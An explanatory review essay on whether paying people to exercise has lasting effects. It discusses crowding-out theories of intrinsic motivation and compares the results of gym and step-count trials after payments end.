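If payment works like a price, a program that needs lasting change should keep paying. Lipman and colleagues draw this conclusion: "long-term behaviour change requires long term behavioural support". As an alternative, they suggest using incentives only where a short-term change is enough. Vaccination is the simplest case, because one visit gives protection without a habit. Quitting smoking during pregnancy is another, since a few months without cigarettes benefit the baby even if the parent later relapses.

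Carrera and colleagues' results also support continuous payment for exercise. They compared paying members for every visit with commitment contracts, in which members who could have had $80 unconditionally agreed to receive it only if they met an attendance target. They estimate that paying everyone per visit would do much more good than the contracts for the same average increase in attendance. Members often chose the contracts by mistake, and about half of those who committed to going more also accepted a contract to go *less*.

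A permanent payment also covers visits people would have made anyway, which is part of why the Dutch insurer's rewards were so expensive. Suppose an employer pays $5 a visit and attendance rises from 1 visit a week to 1.5. The employer then spends $7.50 a week for half an extra visit, or $15 per extra visit. For society as a whole, much of that money is a transfer rather than a cost, but the employer has to pay all of it. The worker gets most of the health benefit, and may have changed jobs before any savings on sick leave or medical care appear. Lipman and colleagues suggest testing payments that are irregular or that shrink as habits form where nobody will fund permanent ones.

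A temporary program can be worth its price even if nothing lasts. In the example at the start of this section, each paid visit takes effort valued at 6 and brings benefits valued at 8, so the person gains 2. A program that adds 12 such visits produces 12 visits' worth of benefit, even if the retained share is zero.

Lipman and colleagues point out that health systems pay for medical treatments that are worth their cost, without requiring them to save money, and that a Dutch advisory group has recommended judging prevention the same way. A requirement to save money would be particularly hard for prevention to meet, because people with unhealthy lifestyles often die younger and so cost the health system less over their lifetimes.

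This defense works well if each gym visit does some good by itself. It works much less well if the aim is to lower someone's risk of heart disease over decades, because a few active weeks would do little unless the person kept exercising.

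## The view that payment weakens the wish to act

Some psychologists think payment can reduce intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, so that once the payment stops, people do less than if nobody had ever paid them. This loss of motivation is known as crowding out. If payment only made the gym cheaper for a while, the worst that could happen when it stopped is that people would go back to what they did before.

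The idea met strong resistance at first. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, recall that most psychologists around 1970 explained behavior by outside rewards and punishments. They expected a rewarded behavior to return to its starting level once the reward stopped, and saw no reason for it to fall below that level.

### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, tested whether paying students to solve puzzles would make them less interested in the puzzles. The 24 students came to three sessions on different days and fitted blocks together to match pictures. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could keep solving puzzles, read magazines or do anything else, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles.

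Psychologists still use this free-choice measure. It is the time people spend on an activity when they could do other things, expect no reward and think nobody is watching.

In the second session, Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them that the money had run out. From the first session to the third, this group's free-choice time fell relative to that of students who had never been offered money, but the difference was marginally significant. Ryan and colleagues, who support Deci's theory, call the findings shaky and doubt that a journal would publish them today.

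Deci also studied two teams of four headline writers at a college newspaper. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster while the paid team hardly improved. In a third experiment, Deci praised students for their puzzle-solving instead of paying them. They kept spending about as much free-choice time on the puzzles, while students who got no praise spent less.

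Calder and Staw (1973), in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, found several problems with these experiments. They set the newspaper experiment aside because the teams were tiny, half of the unpaid team dropped out, and it wasn't clear that writing headlines faster meant enjoying it more. In the puzzle experiment, the paid students spent much more of their break on the puzzles in the second session, so they may have tired of them by the third. The paid and unpaid groups also gave similar ratings when Deci asked how interesting and enjoyable the puzzles were.

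In a 1972 follow-up by Deci, students who received their money before the free-choice period spent more time on the puzzles than unpaid students. This result was also awkward for the theory, because if payment makes people feel that they are working for money, already having the cash should have strengthened that feeling. Deci suggested that the paid students felt overpaid and were working off the debt. Calder and Staw thought this explanation had been made up to fit the result.

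Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) ran an experiment with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with markers. They promised some children an award for drawing, a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon. They gave other children the same award as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, the children could use the markers during ordinary free play. Those who had been promised the award spent about 9% of their time drawing, while those who got no award spent about 17% and those who got a surprise award spent about 18%.

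Children in the surprise group also drew pictures and received the same prize, but they showed no drop, so knowing about the prize in advance seems to have made the difference. The delay also rules out tiredness as an explanation. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar result with toddlers, who became less likely to help an adult after receiving a toy each time they helped, while toddlers who were thanked kept helping.

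### Three explanations for the drop

Deci's explanation, which became known as cognitive evaluation theory, is that people want to feel that they choose their own actions and are good at what they do. A reward can affect both feelings. If people feel controlled by the reward, they come to see the money as their reason for acting and enjoy the activity less. If they take it as a sign that they are doing well, they may enjoy the activity more. Praise usually has the second effect, although praise such as "good, you did as you should" may feel controlling too. The theory also predicts that money for merely turning up will do little harm, because people get it whatever they do once there.

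Lepper and colleagues had a different explanation, which they called overjustification. People work out what they like partly by looking at what they do. A child who draws for no reward can conclude that drawing is fun, but a child who draws for a ribbon can put it down to the ribbon and may decide that drawing isn't much fun, even if it felt just as enjoyable at the time.

Economists added a third explanation, in which people learn something from the offer itself. In a model by Bénabou and Tirole (2003), the person offering the reward knows more than the person receiving it, for example about how unpleasant the task is. Goswami (2016) summarizes the reasoning in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*: people offer incentives mostly for unattractive or difficult tasks, so an offer suggests that the task is unattractive or difficult.

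Suppose an exercise class brings benefits worth 5. A newcomer thinks the effort is equally likely to be 3 or 6, an average of 4.5, and so is willing to go. The employer knows which it is and offers a payment of 2 only if the effort is 6, so a newcomer who gets the offer learns that the effort is 6. The newcomer still goes while the payment lasts, since 5 + 2 is more than 6, but stops when it ends, because 5 is less than 6. An otherwise identical person who never heard of the offer would still expect an effort of 4.5 and be willing to go unpaid.

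But that person would find out how hard the class was by going once. The signal can do lasting harm only if people can't easily check it. A student might take months to find out whether they have a talent for mathematics, and in the meantime a parent's offer of money for passing could suggest that the parent doubts they have it.

### Which rewards do the damage

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and sorted them by what people had to do to get the reward. The table shows the effect on free-choice behavior in standard deviations.

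| Reward for | Effect on free-choice behavior |
|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 |

An effect of −0.40 would equal one minute of an eight-minute break if individual times had a standard deviation of 150 seconds. But according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the same meta-analysis found that unexpected tangible rewards had no effect afterwards and that verbal rewards did not reduce children's later motivation.

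A payment for each gym visit is most like a reward for working on a task, the type of reward that had the largest negative effect. But the studies mostly used short laboratory tasks that people found interesting. They also relied heavily on free-choice behavior, which doesn't always agree with people's own reports. Goswami points out that rewards for doing a task well did not significantly reduce how interesting people said the task was.

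The 1999 analysis was part of a long argument over whether rewards do harm. Cameron and Pierce combined the available studies in 1994 and concluded that the harm was minimal and mattered little for schools. Two years later, Eisenberger and Cameron called the harm a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed. Ryan and colleagues say that Cameron and Pierce entered some numbers wrongly and put some studies in the wrong category.

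Part of the disagreement was about which tasks to include. Rewards can't reduce people's enjoyment of a task they find dull, so averaging over dull and interesting tasks makes the harm look smaller. Cameron, Banko and Pierce analyzed the two kinds of task separately in 2001. For interesting tasks, they too found less free-choice activity after tangible rewards that people expected and that depended little on how well they performed. For dull tasks, they found that rewards increased free-choice activity. They also found no harm from rewards tied closely to the quality of performance, which was their main remaining disagreement with Deci and colleagues.

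Both sides accept that an expected, tangible reward can reduce people's later interest in something they already enjoy, but they disagree about how often this happens in ordinary schools and workplaces. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: More Smoke Than Fire* (2013), for example, argues that outside rewards add to people's own motivation at work and can even increase it.

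Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined four decades of research on intrinsic motivation and performance. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better with or without an incentive, and the link was stronger for the quality of their work than for its quantity. The link was weaker when pay depended directly on performance. These findings suggest that payment and enjoyment can coexist, but they are little evidence of what happens after payment stops, because the analysis mostly covered performance while incentives were in place.

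### Does the drop last?

A single free-choice period can't distinguish a lasting loss of interest from a short rest. Goswami therefore had online workers make 30 choices in a row between a 30-second math puzzle and an entertaining 30-second television commercial. The puzzle was to find two numbers in a grid that added up to 10. People chose it about two-thirds of the time without any reward, so their interest had room to fall.

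Nobody earned a bonus for the first 8 choices. For the next 10, a randomly chosen group earned a bonus of 5 cents for each correct answer. Goswami told them in advance that the bonus applied only to that round, so that its end would not disappoint them. The last 12 choices again had no bonus.

In the first experiment, with 77 people, the paid group chose math 88% of the time during the paid round, compared with 61% in the control group. On the first choice after the bonus ended, the paid group's rate fell to 53%, while the control group's was 72%. If the experiment had stopped there, it would have found substantial crowding out. Over all 12 unpaid choices, however, the paid group averaged 66% and the control group 65%. The paid group's lead had shrunk from 27 percentage points to 1, so about 4% of it remained.

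Goswami then pooled the data from ten such experiments, with 1,098 people. The dip appeared again and lasted about three choices, or 90 seconds. At the first unpaid choice, 41% of the paid group were below their own starting level, compared with 26% of the controls. The paid group then recovered and, over the last round as a whole, chose math slightly more than expected from the controls' choices, though this difference was only just statistically significant. At the end, the paid group also rated the math as slightly more interesting than the controls did.

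Goswami's explanation is that people who have worked harder than usual for a bonus feel entitled to a break. To test this, he varied the paid task, the amount earned and what happened next. The table shows how many people chose the effortful or paid activity at the first opportunity after payment ended.

| What happened | Paid group | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no break | 58% | 63% |
| 5 cents, then an easy 90-second break | 66% | 63% |
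| 5 cents, then 90 seconds of tasks they had to choose | 48% | 63% |
| 1 cent | 45% | 56% |
| 5 cents | 45% | 56% |
| 50 cents | 63% | 56% |
| 5 cents for a different math task | 26% | 47% |
| 5 cents for watching videos | 61% | 61% |
| 5 cents for math, then a choice of spelling or videos | 63% | 65% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much alone, but together they are better explained by a need for a break than by a loss of autonomy. An easy break without choices helped, while letting people choose their own tasks afterwards didn't, though it should have if payment had made them feel controlled. A payment of 5 cents led to a dip but one of 50 cents did not, even though the larger payment should have felt more controlling. Paying people to watch enjoyable videos, which takes almost no effort, had no effect afterwards. The dip was specific to the paid task, as people who had earned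 money for math were about as willing as the controls to do spelling.

Over the whole unpaid round, the 50-cent group chose math 74% of the time, compared with 60% in the 5-cent group and 53% among the controls. Both paid groups had chosen math 89% of the time while earning money, so neither practice nor a simple build-up of habit can explain the later difference. Goswami suggests that the larger reward gave people good associations with the task. When the unpaid task was spelling instead of math, the 50-cent group showed no such gain.

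Another experiment separated payment from extra work. A computer assigned everyone either 6 or 9 math puzzles out of 10 tasks, and Goswami paid only some participants. People assigned 9 puzzles were less likely to choose math immediately afterwards than people assigned 6 (42% compared with 54%), and payment made no reliable difference. This is good evidence that effort contributes to the dip, but it tests Deci's theory less well. The computer took the choice away from everyone, including unpaid participants, so there may have been little sense of autonomy left for payment to reduce.

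A short dip can still matter if people make a lasting decision during it. In one experiment, Goswami asked people right after the paid round to choose math or videos for the whole last round. In the paid group, 43% chose math, compared with 60% of the controls, a marginally significant difference. With a 90-second break before the decision, 64% of the paid group chose math. A gym that asks people to renew their membership on the day their rewards end could therefore lose some who would have renewed later, although nobody knows whether people need a break of minutes or weeks after a month of exercise.

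The last round took only about six minutes, so these experiments can't show what happens over days or months. A 90-second rest also can't explain the drops in earlier studies with longer gaps. Deci's puzzle students came back at least a day after the paid session, and the gap for the nursery-school children was a week or more. Goswami's criticism applies mainly to the many experiments with adults that measured free choice once, straight after the reward. Goswami and Urminsky later published this research in a psychology journal as *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement* (2017).

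A brain-scanning experiment that Ryan and colleagues describe offers some support for a longer-lasting loss. Japanese volunteers who expected money for doing well at a stopwatch game chose to play it less in their free time than volunteers who received a surprise payment. In a second session without rewards, the first group also showed less activity in brain areas that respond to reward. This could mean that they enjoyed the game less, or that they were disappointed that it no longer paid.

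### Favors, fines and obligations

The best-known case of lasting harm outside the laboratory involves a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten daycare centers in Haifa, Israel, where some parents picked up their children late. Six centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, small compared with the monthly fee, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled. The centers dropped the fine after about three months, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study. Lateness did not rise in this way at the four centers without a fine.

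A likely explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned extra time into something they could buy. Removing the fine lowered the price to zero without bringing the guilt back. Parents may also have learned from the small fine that the centers didn't think lateness was very serious, which would be close to Bénabou and Tirole's explanation. The result doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

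The fine increased the behavior it was supposed to discourage even while it was in force, whereas a gym payment usually increases visits until it ends. A closer parallel to gym payments is a Swiss experiment by Meier (2007), which Gneezy and colleagues describe. University students decided each semester whether to give to two social funds. An anonymous donor covered part of the donation for a randomly chosen group, and those students gave more while the subsidy lasted. After it ended, they gave less than students who had never had a subsidy.

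In both cases people had been acting partly out of consideration for someone else, and a payment or a fine may have changed what they thought they owed. Most people don't go to the gym as a favor. Studying may be more like the daycare case when a student works hard to please a teacher, because being paid could lead the student to treat the work as a job.

### People with little enjoyment to lose

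Supporters of the crowding-out theory choose interesting tasks because a reward can't reduce enjoyment that isn't there. For the 1999 meta-analysis, Deci and colleagues required tasks to score at least the midpoint on a scale of interest and enjoyment. Many people who need to be paid to exercise would rate the gym below the midpoint. Cognitive evaluation theory and overjustification therefore predict that payment will do little harm to them and more to people who already exercise for pleasure. The slight fall in attendance among the few San Diego regulars fits this prediction.

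The prediction is less clear for people who dislike exercise but do it for their health. They have little intrinsic motivation in the strict sense, but they may still feel that going to the gym is their own decision. Ryan and colleagues report that later versions of the theory extend the need for autonomy to such actions. A payment could then weaken someone's commitment to staying healthy even if they never enjoyed exercise.

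Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts the opposite pattern from the two psychological theories, with any harm from payment greatest among people who have never been to a gym and shrinking once they have tried it. Newcomers might conclude that exercise must be unpleasant if an employer has to pay people to do it, whereas regulars already know what the gym is like and learn almost nothing from the offer. An experiment could separate the explanations by recording how much people exercised and how much they enjoyed it before the offer, then checking who exercised less afterwards.

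None of these theories fully fits the evidence on who is affected. The dip Goswami found occurred both in people who had often chosen math before the bonus and in people who had rarely chosen it. This makes sense if they wanted a break, but not if the bonus had reduced their enjoyment. In an attendance scheme in Indian schools, the students who did worse after the rewards ended were those who had attended least beforehand. A temporary payment may therefore do harm even when people enjoy the activity little at the start.

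## How much exercise remains after payment ends

In randomized experiments, people paid to exercise usually keep exercising slightly more than controls after the payments stop. How much of the gain remains varies between experiments. In the two best-known gym experiments, both with students, roughly half of it persisted for two or three months. In later gym experiments, about a fifth or less remained, while a much-cited analysis of walking trials appears to report 85%.

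### Students paid for eight visits

Charness and Gneezy ran the first of their two experiments at the University of Chicago with 120 students whose fees included gym membership. They offered 80 of the students $25 to visit the gym once in the following week. When these students came back, the researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them another $100 for eight more visits over four weeks. The other 40 students were controls. The table shows average visits per week in Chicago and in the later San Diego experiment. The "after" figures cover seven weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego.

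| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, eight visits | 0.60 | 1.24 | +0.64 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| Chicago, controls | 0.59 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 | +0.94 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 | +0.25 |
| San Diego, controls | 0.81 | 1.10 | +0.29 |

The cleanest comparison in Chicago is between the eight-visit and one-visit groups, because the controls came to separate sessions. Acland and Levy later reanalyzed the weekly records for these two groups and estimated that the eight-visit offer added 1.497 visits a week during the paid month and 0.640 afterwards, so 43% of the increase remained.

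For San Diego, Royer and colleagues estimated that payment added 1.22 visits a week during the paid month. After payment ended, the eight-visit group's gain was 0.65 visits a week larger than the controls' gain, so about 53% of the effect remained. Using the simple difference in visits between the groups, which was 0.36 a week, the retained share would be only 30%.

These averages combine students who changed a lot with students who hardly changed. In Chicago, 13 of the 40 students in the eight-visit group increased their visits by at least one a week, compared with 2 in the one-visit group and 1 among the controls. In San Diego, 24 of 60 students in the eight-visit group made the same increase, compared with 5 of 39 controls. After accounting for the increases among controls, the requirement made a large lasting difference to fewer than a third of the students, even in these successful experiments.

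Gym records can't show whether people exercised more overall or only moved their workouts to the gym, so in San Diego, Charness and Gneezy also measured students' body fat and weight at the start and 20 weeks later. In the eight-visit group, body fat fell by 0.78 percentage points and weight fell by 0.34 kg. Among the controls, body fat rose by 1.41 points and weight rose by 0.57 kg.

This suggests that at least some of the exercise was new, although much of the difference arose because the controls got less fit. According to Royer and colleagues, the eight-visit requirement added only 0.04 gym visits a week in the students' own exercise logs, compared with 1.22 in the entry records. They doubt that the logs are reliable, but students switching from other gyms could also explain part of the gap.

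After payment ended in San Diego, weekly attendance fell by about 0.01 visits each week, a decline that could have been due to chance. Charness and Gneezy calculate that at this rate the gain among previously irregular gym-goers would take 120 weeks to disappear. That projection goes far beyond the 13 weeks of records, which came from term time, and an experiment that tracked people through a vacation had a less encouraging result.

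### The repeat at Berkeley

Acland and Levy modeled their experiment closely on the one in Chicago. They recruited 120 students and staff, of whom 111 remained in the analysis. Because they paid everyone for a first visit, their control group corresponds to the one-visit group in Chicago.

Their offer of $100 for eight visits in a month added 1.449 visits a week while it ran, almost the same as in Chicago. In the eight weeks between the end of payment and the winter break, the paid group made 0.188 more visits a week than expected from the controls, which gives a retained share of 13%. Over the following semester, the difference was 0.096 visits, or 7% of the original effect, and could easily have been due to chance. (Acland and Levy's text gives 0.047 for this later period, but in their table of results that number is the change among the controls.)

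Even the 13% is doubtful, because the later comment on this experiment found misreported estimates and did not confirm that a habit formed. If the published figure and its margin of error are right, the retained share could be anywhere from about zero to 26%. The same calculation for Chicago gives 18% to 68%. The ranges overlap, so the two experiments could have had the same true effect. Acland and Levy's own test found that if the effects were equal, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

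If the difference is real, it is more puzzling given who took part. Acland and Levy recruited only people who said they did not regularly use a gym, because Charness and Gneezy's whole effect had come from such people. In Chicago, students who had gone less than once a week before the experiment went from 0.10 visits a week to 1.09, while comparable students in the one-visit group increased by only 0.10 visits a week. The Berkeley experiment should therefore have had a larger lasting effect than the Chicago average.

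One possible reason is that the two experiments used different definitions of inactivity. Charness and Gneezy looked only at campus gym records, so their irregular gym-goers could include people who ran or played sports elsewhere and were fit enough to get used to the gym quickly. Acland and Levy excluded people who regularly attended any fitness facility, and 64% of their participants had no gym membership at the start. Their participants may have needed longer to become comfortable with exercise.

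The Berkeley controls also received some encouragement after the paid month. The researchers gave most participants in both groups a coupon worth $1 to $7 for each gym visit in one particular week, as part of a test of how well people predict their own attendance. They left that week out of the main comparison, but the coupons could have affected attendance in later weeks. They found no reliable difference between the groups in the coupon weeks, but there were too few of these weeks to tell much about whether the earlier payment still had an effect.

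The simplest explanation is that the Chicago estimate was too high. The estimate is based on 80 people, and a small experiment is more likely to attract attention if chance makes its result look large. Later experiments tend to find smaller effects, even when the original researchers did nothing wrong.

At the end of the paid month, participants in both groups predicted two to four times as many visits as they went on to make. An employer who judged a program by asking people whether they planned to keep exercising would badly overestimate its effect.

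### Office workers and new gym members

Royer and colleagues followed employees for a year, with 363 in the payment-only group and 290 in the control group. The paid employees received $10 a visit and a month's free membership of the company gym, and new members got $20 for joining. The figures here exclude a third group, which was also offered a commitment contract after the paid month.

Payment added 0.56 visits a week during the four paid weeks, roughly doubling attendance. In weeks 5 to 13, the difference was 0.11 visits a week, or 20% of the original increase, and most of it came soon after payment ended. In weeks 14 to 52, the difference was 0.06 visits a week, or 11% of the original increase, which could have been due to chance.

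A small weekly effect can add up over most of a year, so a low retained share doesn't by itself mean that the unpaid visits are negligible. The four paid weeks produced about 2.2 extra visits per person (4 × 0.56). The remaining 48 weeks produced about 3.3 (9 × 0.11 + 39 × 0.06), so by these estimates more than half of the extra visits came after the payments stopped. However, the estimate of 0.06 extra visits per week is too uncertain for an employer to count on.

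Gym fees may partly explain why employees kept less of the gain than the students in Chicago and San Diego. Students at both universities could keep using their gym at no extra charge. Employees who had joined during the free month had to start paying $12.96 every two weeks to stay members.

Some of the employees' extra visits also replaced other exercise. Royer and colleagues estimate from a survey in the last week of the paid month that about 70% of the extra gym visits were new exercise. Among non-members who already exercised as much as they wanted, about 74% of the increase came from moving existing exercise to the company gym. Someone who switched to the company gym and stayed would look like a lasting success in the entry records, even if they exercised no more than before.

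*Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2017) tested whether payment works better for people who have just decided to change. The experiment included 690 new members of a private gym in the Midwest. Depending on their group, members could earn a $30 gift card, a $60 gift card or a product worth about $30 by going at least nine times in their first six weeks. The control group got a $30 gift card regardless of attendance.

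These members expected to go three times a week, but the controls' attendance fell from two visits in the first week to about one by the end of the second month. The offers added only 0.85 visits in total over six weeks, compared with an average of 9.41 among the controls. Over the next six weeks, the difference was 0.18 visits. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The offers may have done little because members expected to earn the reward anyway and so had little reason to change their plans. On average they put their chance of making nine visits at about 78%, but only 48% of the control group made that many. The target also seems to have discouraged some people. The $60 offer raised the share of members who made nine visits by 12 percentage points, but more members in that group also went only once.

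The table compares the gym experiments.

| Participants | Time after payment | Extra weekly visits while paid | Extra weekly visits afterwards | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago students | 7 weeks | 1.50 | 0.64 | 43% |
| San Diego students | 13 weeks | 1.22 | 0.65 | 53% |
| Berkeley students and staff | First 8 weeks | 1.45 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Berkeley students and staff | Semester after winter break | 1.45 | 0.10 | 7% |
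| Company employees | First 9 weeks | 0.56 | 0.11 | 20% |
| Company employees | Next 39 weeks | 0.56 | 0.06 | 11% |
| New gym members | 6 weeks | 0.14 | 0.03 | 21% |

The 21% for new gym members is unreliable because it divides one uncertain number by another. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as age and past exercise, Carrera and colleagues estimate 0.98 extra visits during the paid weeks and 0.45 afterwards, which would raise the retained share to 46%. When they count everyone who got an offer, including people who declined to join the study, the difference after payment ends is −0.02 visits, so the retained share is negative. Their experiment is good evidence that modest rewards did little for new members, but it can't show how well a larger initial gain would have lasted.

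### Fifty-four programs at one gym chain

In 2021, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, with 61,293 members of an American gym chain, in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*. This is the very large gym experiment in Winkler-Schor and Brauer's review. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week digital programs to encourage exercise. The most effective program gave members a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout.

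During the four weeks they ran, 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. Only 8% had a measurable effect afterward. These percentages count programs that passed a statistical test. They don't measure how much of each program's effect remained, so a program without a measurable effect afterward may still have had some effect.

Suppose a program adds 0.30 visits a week, with a margin of error of 0.20. The effect is clearly above zero, so the program counts as a success. If a quarter of the effect survives after payment ends, the difference is 0.075 visits, which is indistinguishable from zero with the same margin of error, so the program counts as a failure. Nearly all successful programs could fail the later test even if every one of them kept a quarter of its effect.

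Milkman and colleagues found that, among the programs that had worked, the share of the original gain that remained later was similar to that in earlier research. The results therefore fit a modest lasting effect better than a complete return to the unpaid level of exercise.

Winkler-Schor and Brauer count 4 of 53 programs that passed the later test, but those four may not have been especially good at building habits. In 53 tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or three programs would pass by chance even if none had a lasting effect, although some of those would show a decrease in attendance. A new trial of the same four programs would be needed to tell whether their effects were real.

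### Why the walking trials look so different

The 85% figure comes from a review by Mitchell, Orstad and colleagues. *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults* covered 23 randomized trials published between 2012 and May 2018, with 6,074 participants and rewards of about $1.40 a day. In the pooled results of the trials that counted steps, incentives added 607 steps a day while they ran and 514 after they stopped.

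In the same review, 20 of 22 trials found a benefit during payment, but only 4 of 18 found one afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these counts did not agree with the pooled results, but later work sometimes repeats only the step figures. For example, *Does a walking intervention work equally in low and high walkable areas?* gives the 607 and 514 without the counts.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many small trials can each be inconclusive while their average is clear. The pooled estimate of 514 steps came from nine trials and had a margin of error of about 201. If nine equally precise trials had each found 514 extra steps with a margin of error of 603, each result would be compatible with no effect, so the count of trials showing a clear effect would be zero out of nine. Averaging them would divide the margin of error by three, to 201, and the combined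 effect would be clearly above zero.

The count also covered 18 trials, twice the number that reported steps after payment ended. The others may have measured gym visits or minutes of exercise, and their effects may have faded more. If so, the count would better represent exercise in general, and the pooled figure would apply only to walking.

The 85% is still unreliable, because the gain of 607 steps a day during payment came from 12 trials and the gain of 514 afterward came from only nine of them. Suppose those nine trials had added 700 steps a day during payment and the other three had added 328. With equal weights, the average for all 12 would be 607, but the retained share in the nine would be 514/700, or 73%. If the nine had instead added fewer than 607 steps during payment, their retained share would be higher than 85%. Even if 607 were exactly right for the nine trials, the margin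 of error around 514 means the retained share could be anywhere from 52% to 118%.

Missing data could also make walking look more persistent than gym attendance. Gym records show zero visits for someone who stays home, but researchers may treat a day without step-counter data as missing. If the people who go back to walking less are also the ones who stop wearing the device, the remaining data will come disproportionately from people who kept up their walking.

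Step counters may have a lasting effect of their own. Chaudhry, Wahlich and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of step-count monitoring interventions on physical activity*, found that monitoring steps increased walking over the longer term, and that adding counseling or incentives had no clear further benefit. If a trial gives the paid group a tracker and the controls nothing, part of the later difference may come from the tracker. *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Physical Activity* (2020), a review of 51 trials, avoided this problem by including only trials whose groups differed only in the incentive.

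In Western University's *study cents make sense for physical activity* (2019), a news article about the review, Mitchell said that the evidence "contradicts the prevailing sentiment that extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation". The review's pooled figures do count against the idea that payment usually leaves people walking less than the controls. But they can't rule out that payment reduced enjoyment while some other lasting benefit outweighed the loss, or that it harmed a minority of people. The review discloses that Mitchell advised a company that ran a rewards app and held stock options in it.

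A newer review by some of the same researchers found that a smaller share of the effect remained. *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults* (Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues, 2025) covered 29 trials published between June 2018 and March 2024, with 9,604 participants. Incentives raised daily steps by 0.52 standard deviations during payment and by 0.20 afterwards, so about 38% of the effect remained. The later effect was only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.40.

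This share has the same weakness as the 85%, because most of the trials stopped measuring when payment ended. Only eight of the 29 reported activity after the last payment, on average 7.3 weeks later, and three of those eight found a benefit. The two reviews cover different years, so their counts can be combined, and in total 7 of 26 trials found that people were still more active after payment ended. Most of the trials were probably too small to detect an effect of the size the pooled results suggest.

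*Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*, a 2019 trial, reports one of the smaller effects. During two weeks of payment, the paid groups walked 135 more steps a day than the controls, with a margin of error of 94. The researchers found no significant difference in the three weeks after payment ended. If 38% of the effect had persisted, the later difference would have been about 51 steps a day, which they would probably have missed with that margin of error.

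### Large walking programs without control groups

City programs have far more participants than most trials, but it is harder to tell what effect their rewards had. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* (Joo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines a program in Seoul that paid people about $0.20 in points for each day with at least 7,000 steps. For one week in March 2022, the city doubled the reward. The researchers looked at 27,833 participants who had been reaching the target on fewer than three days a week.

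During the bonus week, 3,835 of them reached it on at least three days. Half of this group had fallen back below three days within about three weeks of the bonus ending. The 50% who remained are not a reliable measure of retention, because the researchers chose these people for having had a good week. Some would have had one without a bonus, perhaps because the weather was better or they had more time, and would then have gone back to normal. Average steps across all 27,833 people fell during the bonus week, from 2,857 to 2,244 a day.

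People could also still earn the basic reward after the bonus ended, so payment had not stopped. Without a control group, the researchers can't tell how much of the relapse was due to losing the bonus.

People can lose interest even while a reward continues. In Yokohama, adults uploaded their step counts to earn entries in a prize draw. Of 30,530 participants aged 40 to 74, about 17% left within six months, another 12% left in the next six months, and 62% had left by the end of a follow-up of up to four years. Some may have kept walking without uploading their steps. But if many did stop, a one-month trial would overstate how much exercise a permanent reward would produce. Part of the decline after a short payment ends may also happen because the novelty wears off, as it would have if payment had continued.

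### Who keeps exercising

In Charness and Gneezy's experiments, the lasting gains came entirely from students who had gone to the gym less than once a week. In Chicago, 12 of the 27 such students in the eight-visit group became regulars, averaging at least one visit a week after payment ended, as did 26 of 49 in San Diego. Attendance among existing regulars in San Diego suggested crowding out, but there was no sign of it in Chicago, where regulars' attendance fell by 0.07 visits a week in both the eight-visit group and the control group.

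Royer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated employees who already belonged to the company gym from those who did not. The table shows extra visits per week, with the retained share in brackets.

| Employees | Weeks 1–4, paid | Weeks 5–13 | Weeks 14–52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym members | 0.87 | 0.15 (17%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| Non-members | 0.38 | 0.09 (24%) | 0.09 (24%) |

Members responded more strongly to the money, but over the rest of the year they went no more often than members in the control group. Non-members gained less from the payments but kept about a quarter of that gain, with no sign of fading. Since non-members made up 64% of the employees, their 0.09 extra visits account for nearly all of the 0.06 extra visits in the whole group. The difference between members and non-members is uncertain because the estimate for members has a wide margin of error.

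The gain among non-members lasted, which fits a one-time obstacle to starting exercise better than a fading habit. If the habit had been fading, their gain should have shrunk during the year.

The least active people may not be the best candidates, however. Royer and colleagues divided the employees into thirds by how much they had exercised before. In the two months after payment, the middle third were 7 percentage points more likely than the controls to visit the gym in a given week. The least active third showed no gain, and the most active third were 2 points less likely to go, a difference well within the margin of error. The lasting gain appeared among men but not women. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and dividing data in many ways will produce some differences by chance.

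Among Carrera and colleagues' new gym members, those who had exercised at most one day a week in the previous year made 1.07 extra visits during the six paid weeks and 0.83 in the six weeks after payment ended. The more active members made 0.88 and 0.05 extra visits over the same two periods. None of the four estimates can be distinguished from zero, though the difference between the groups would be important if it were confirmed.

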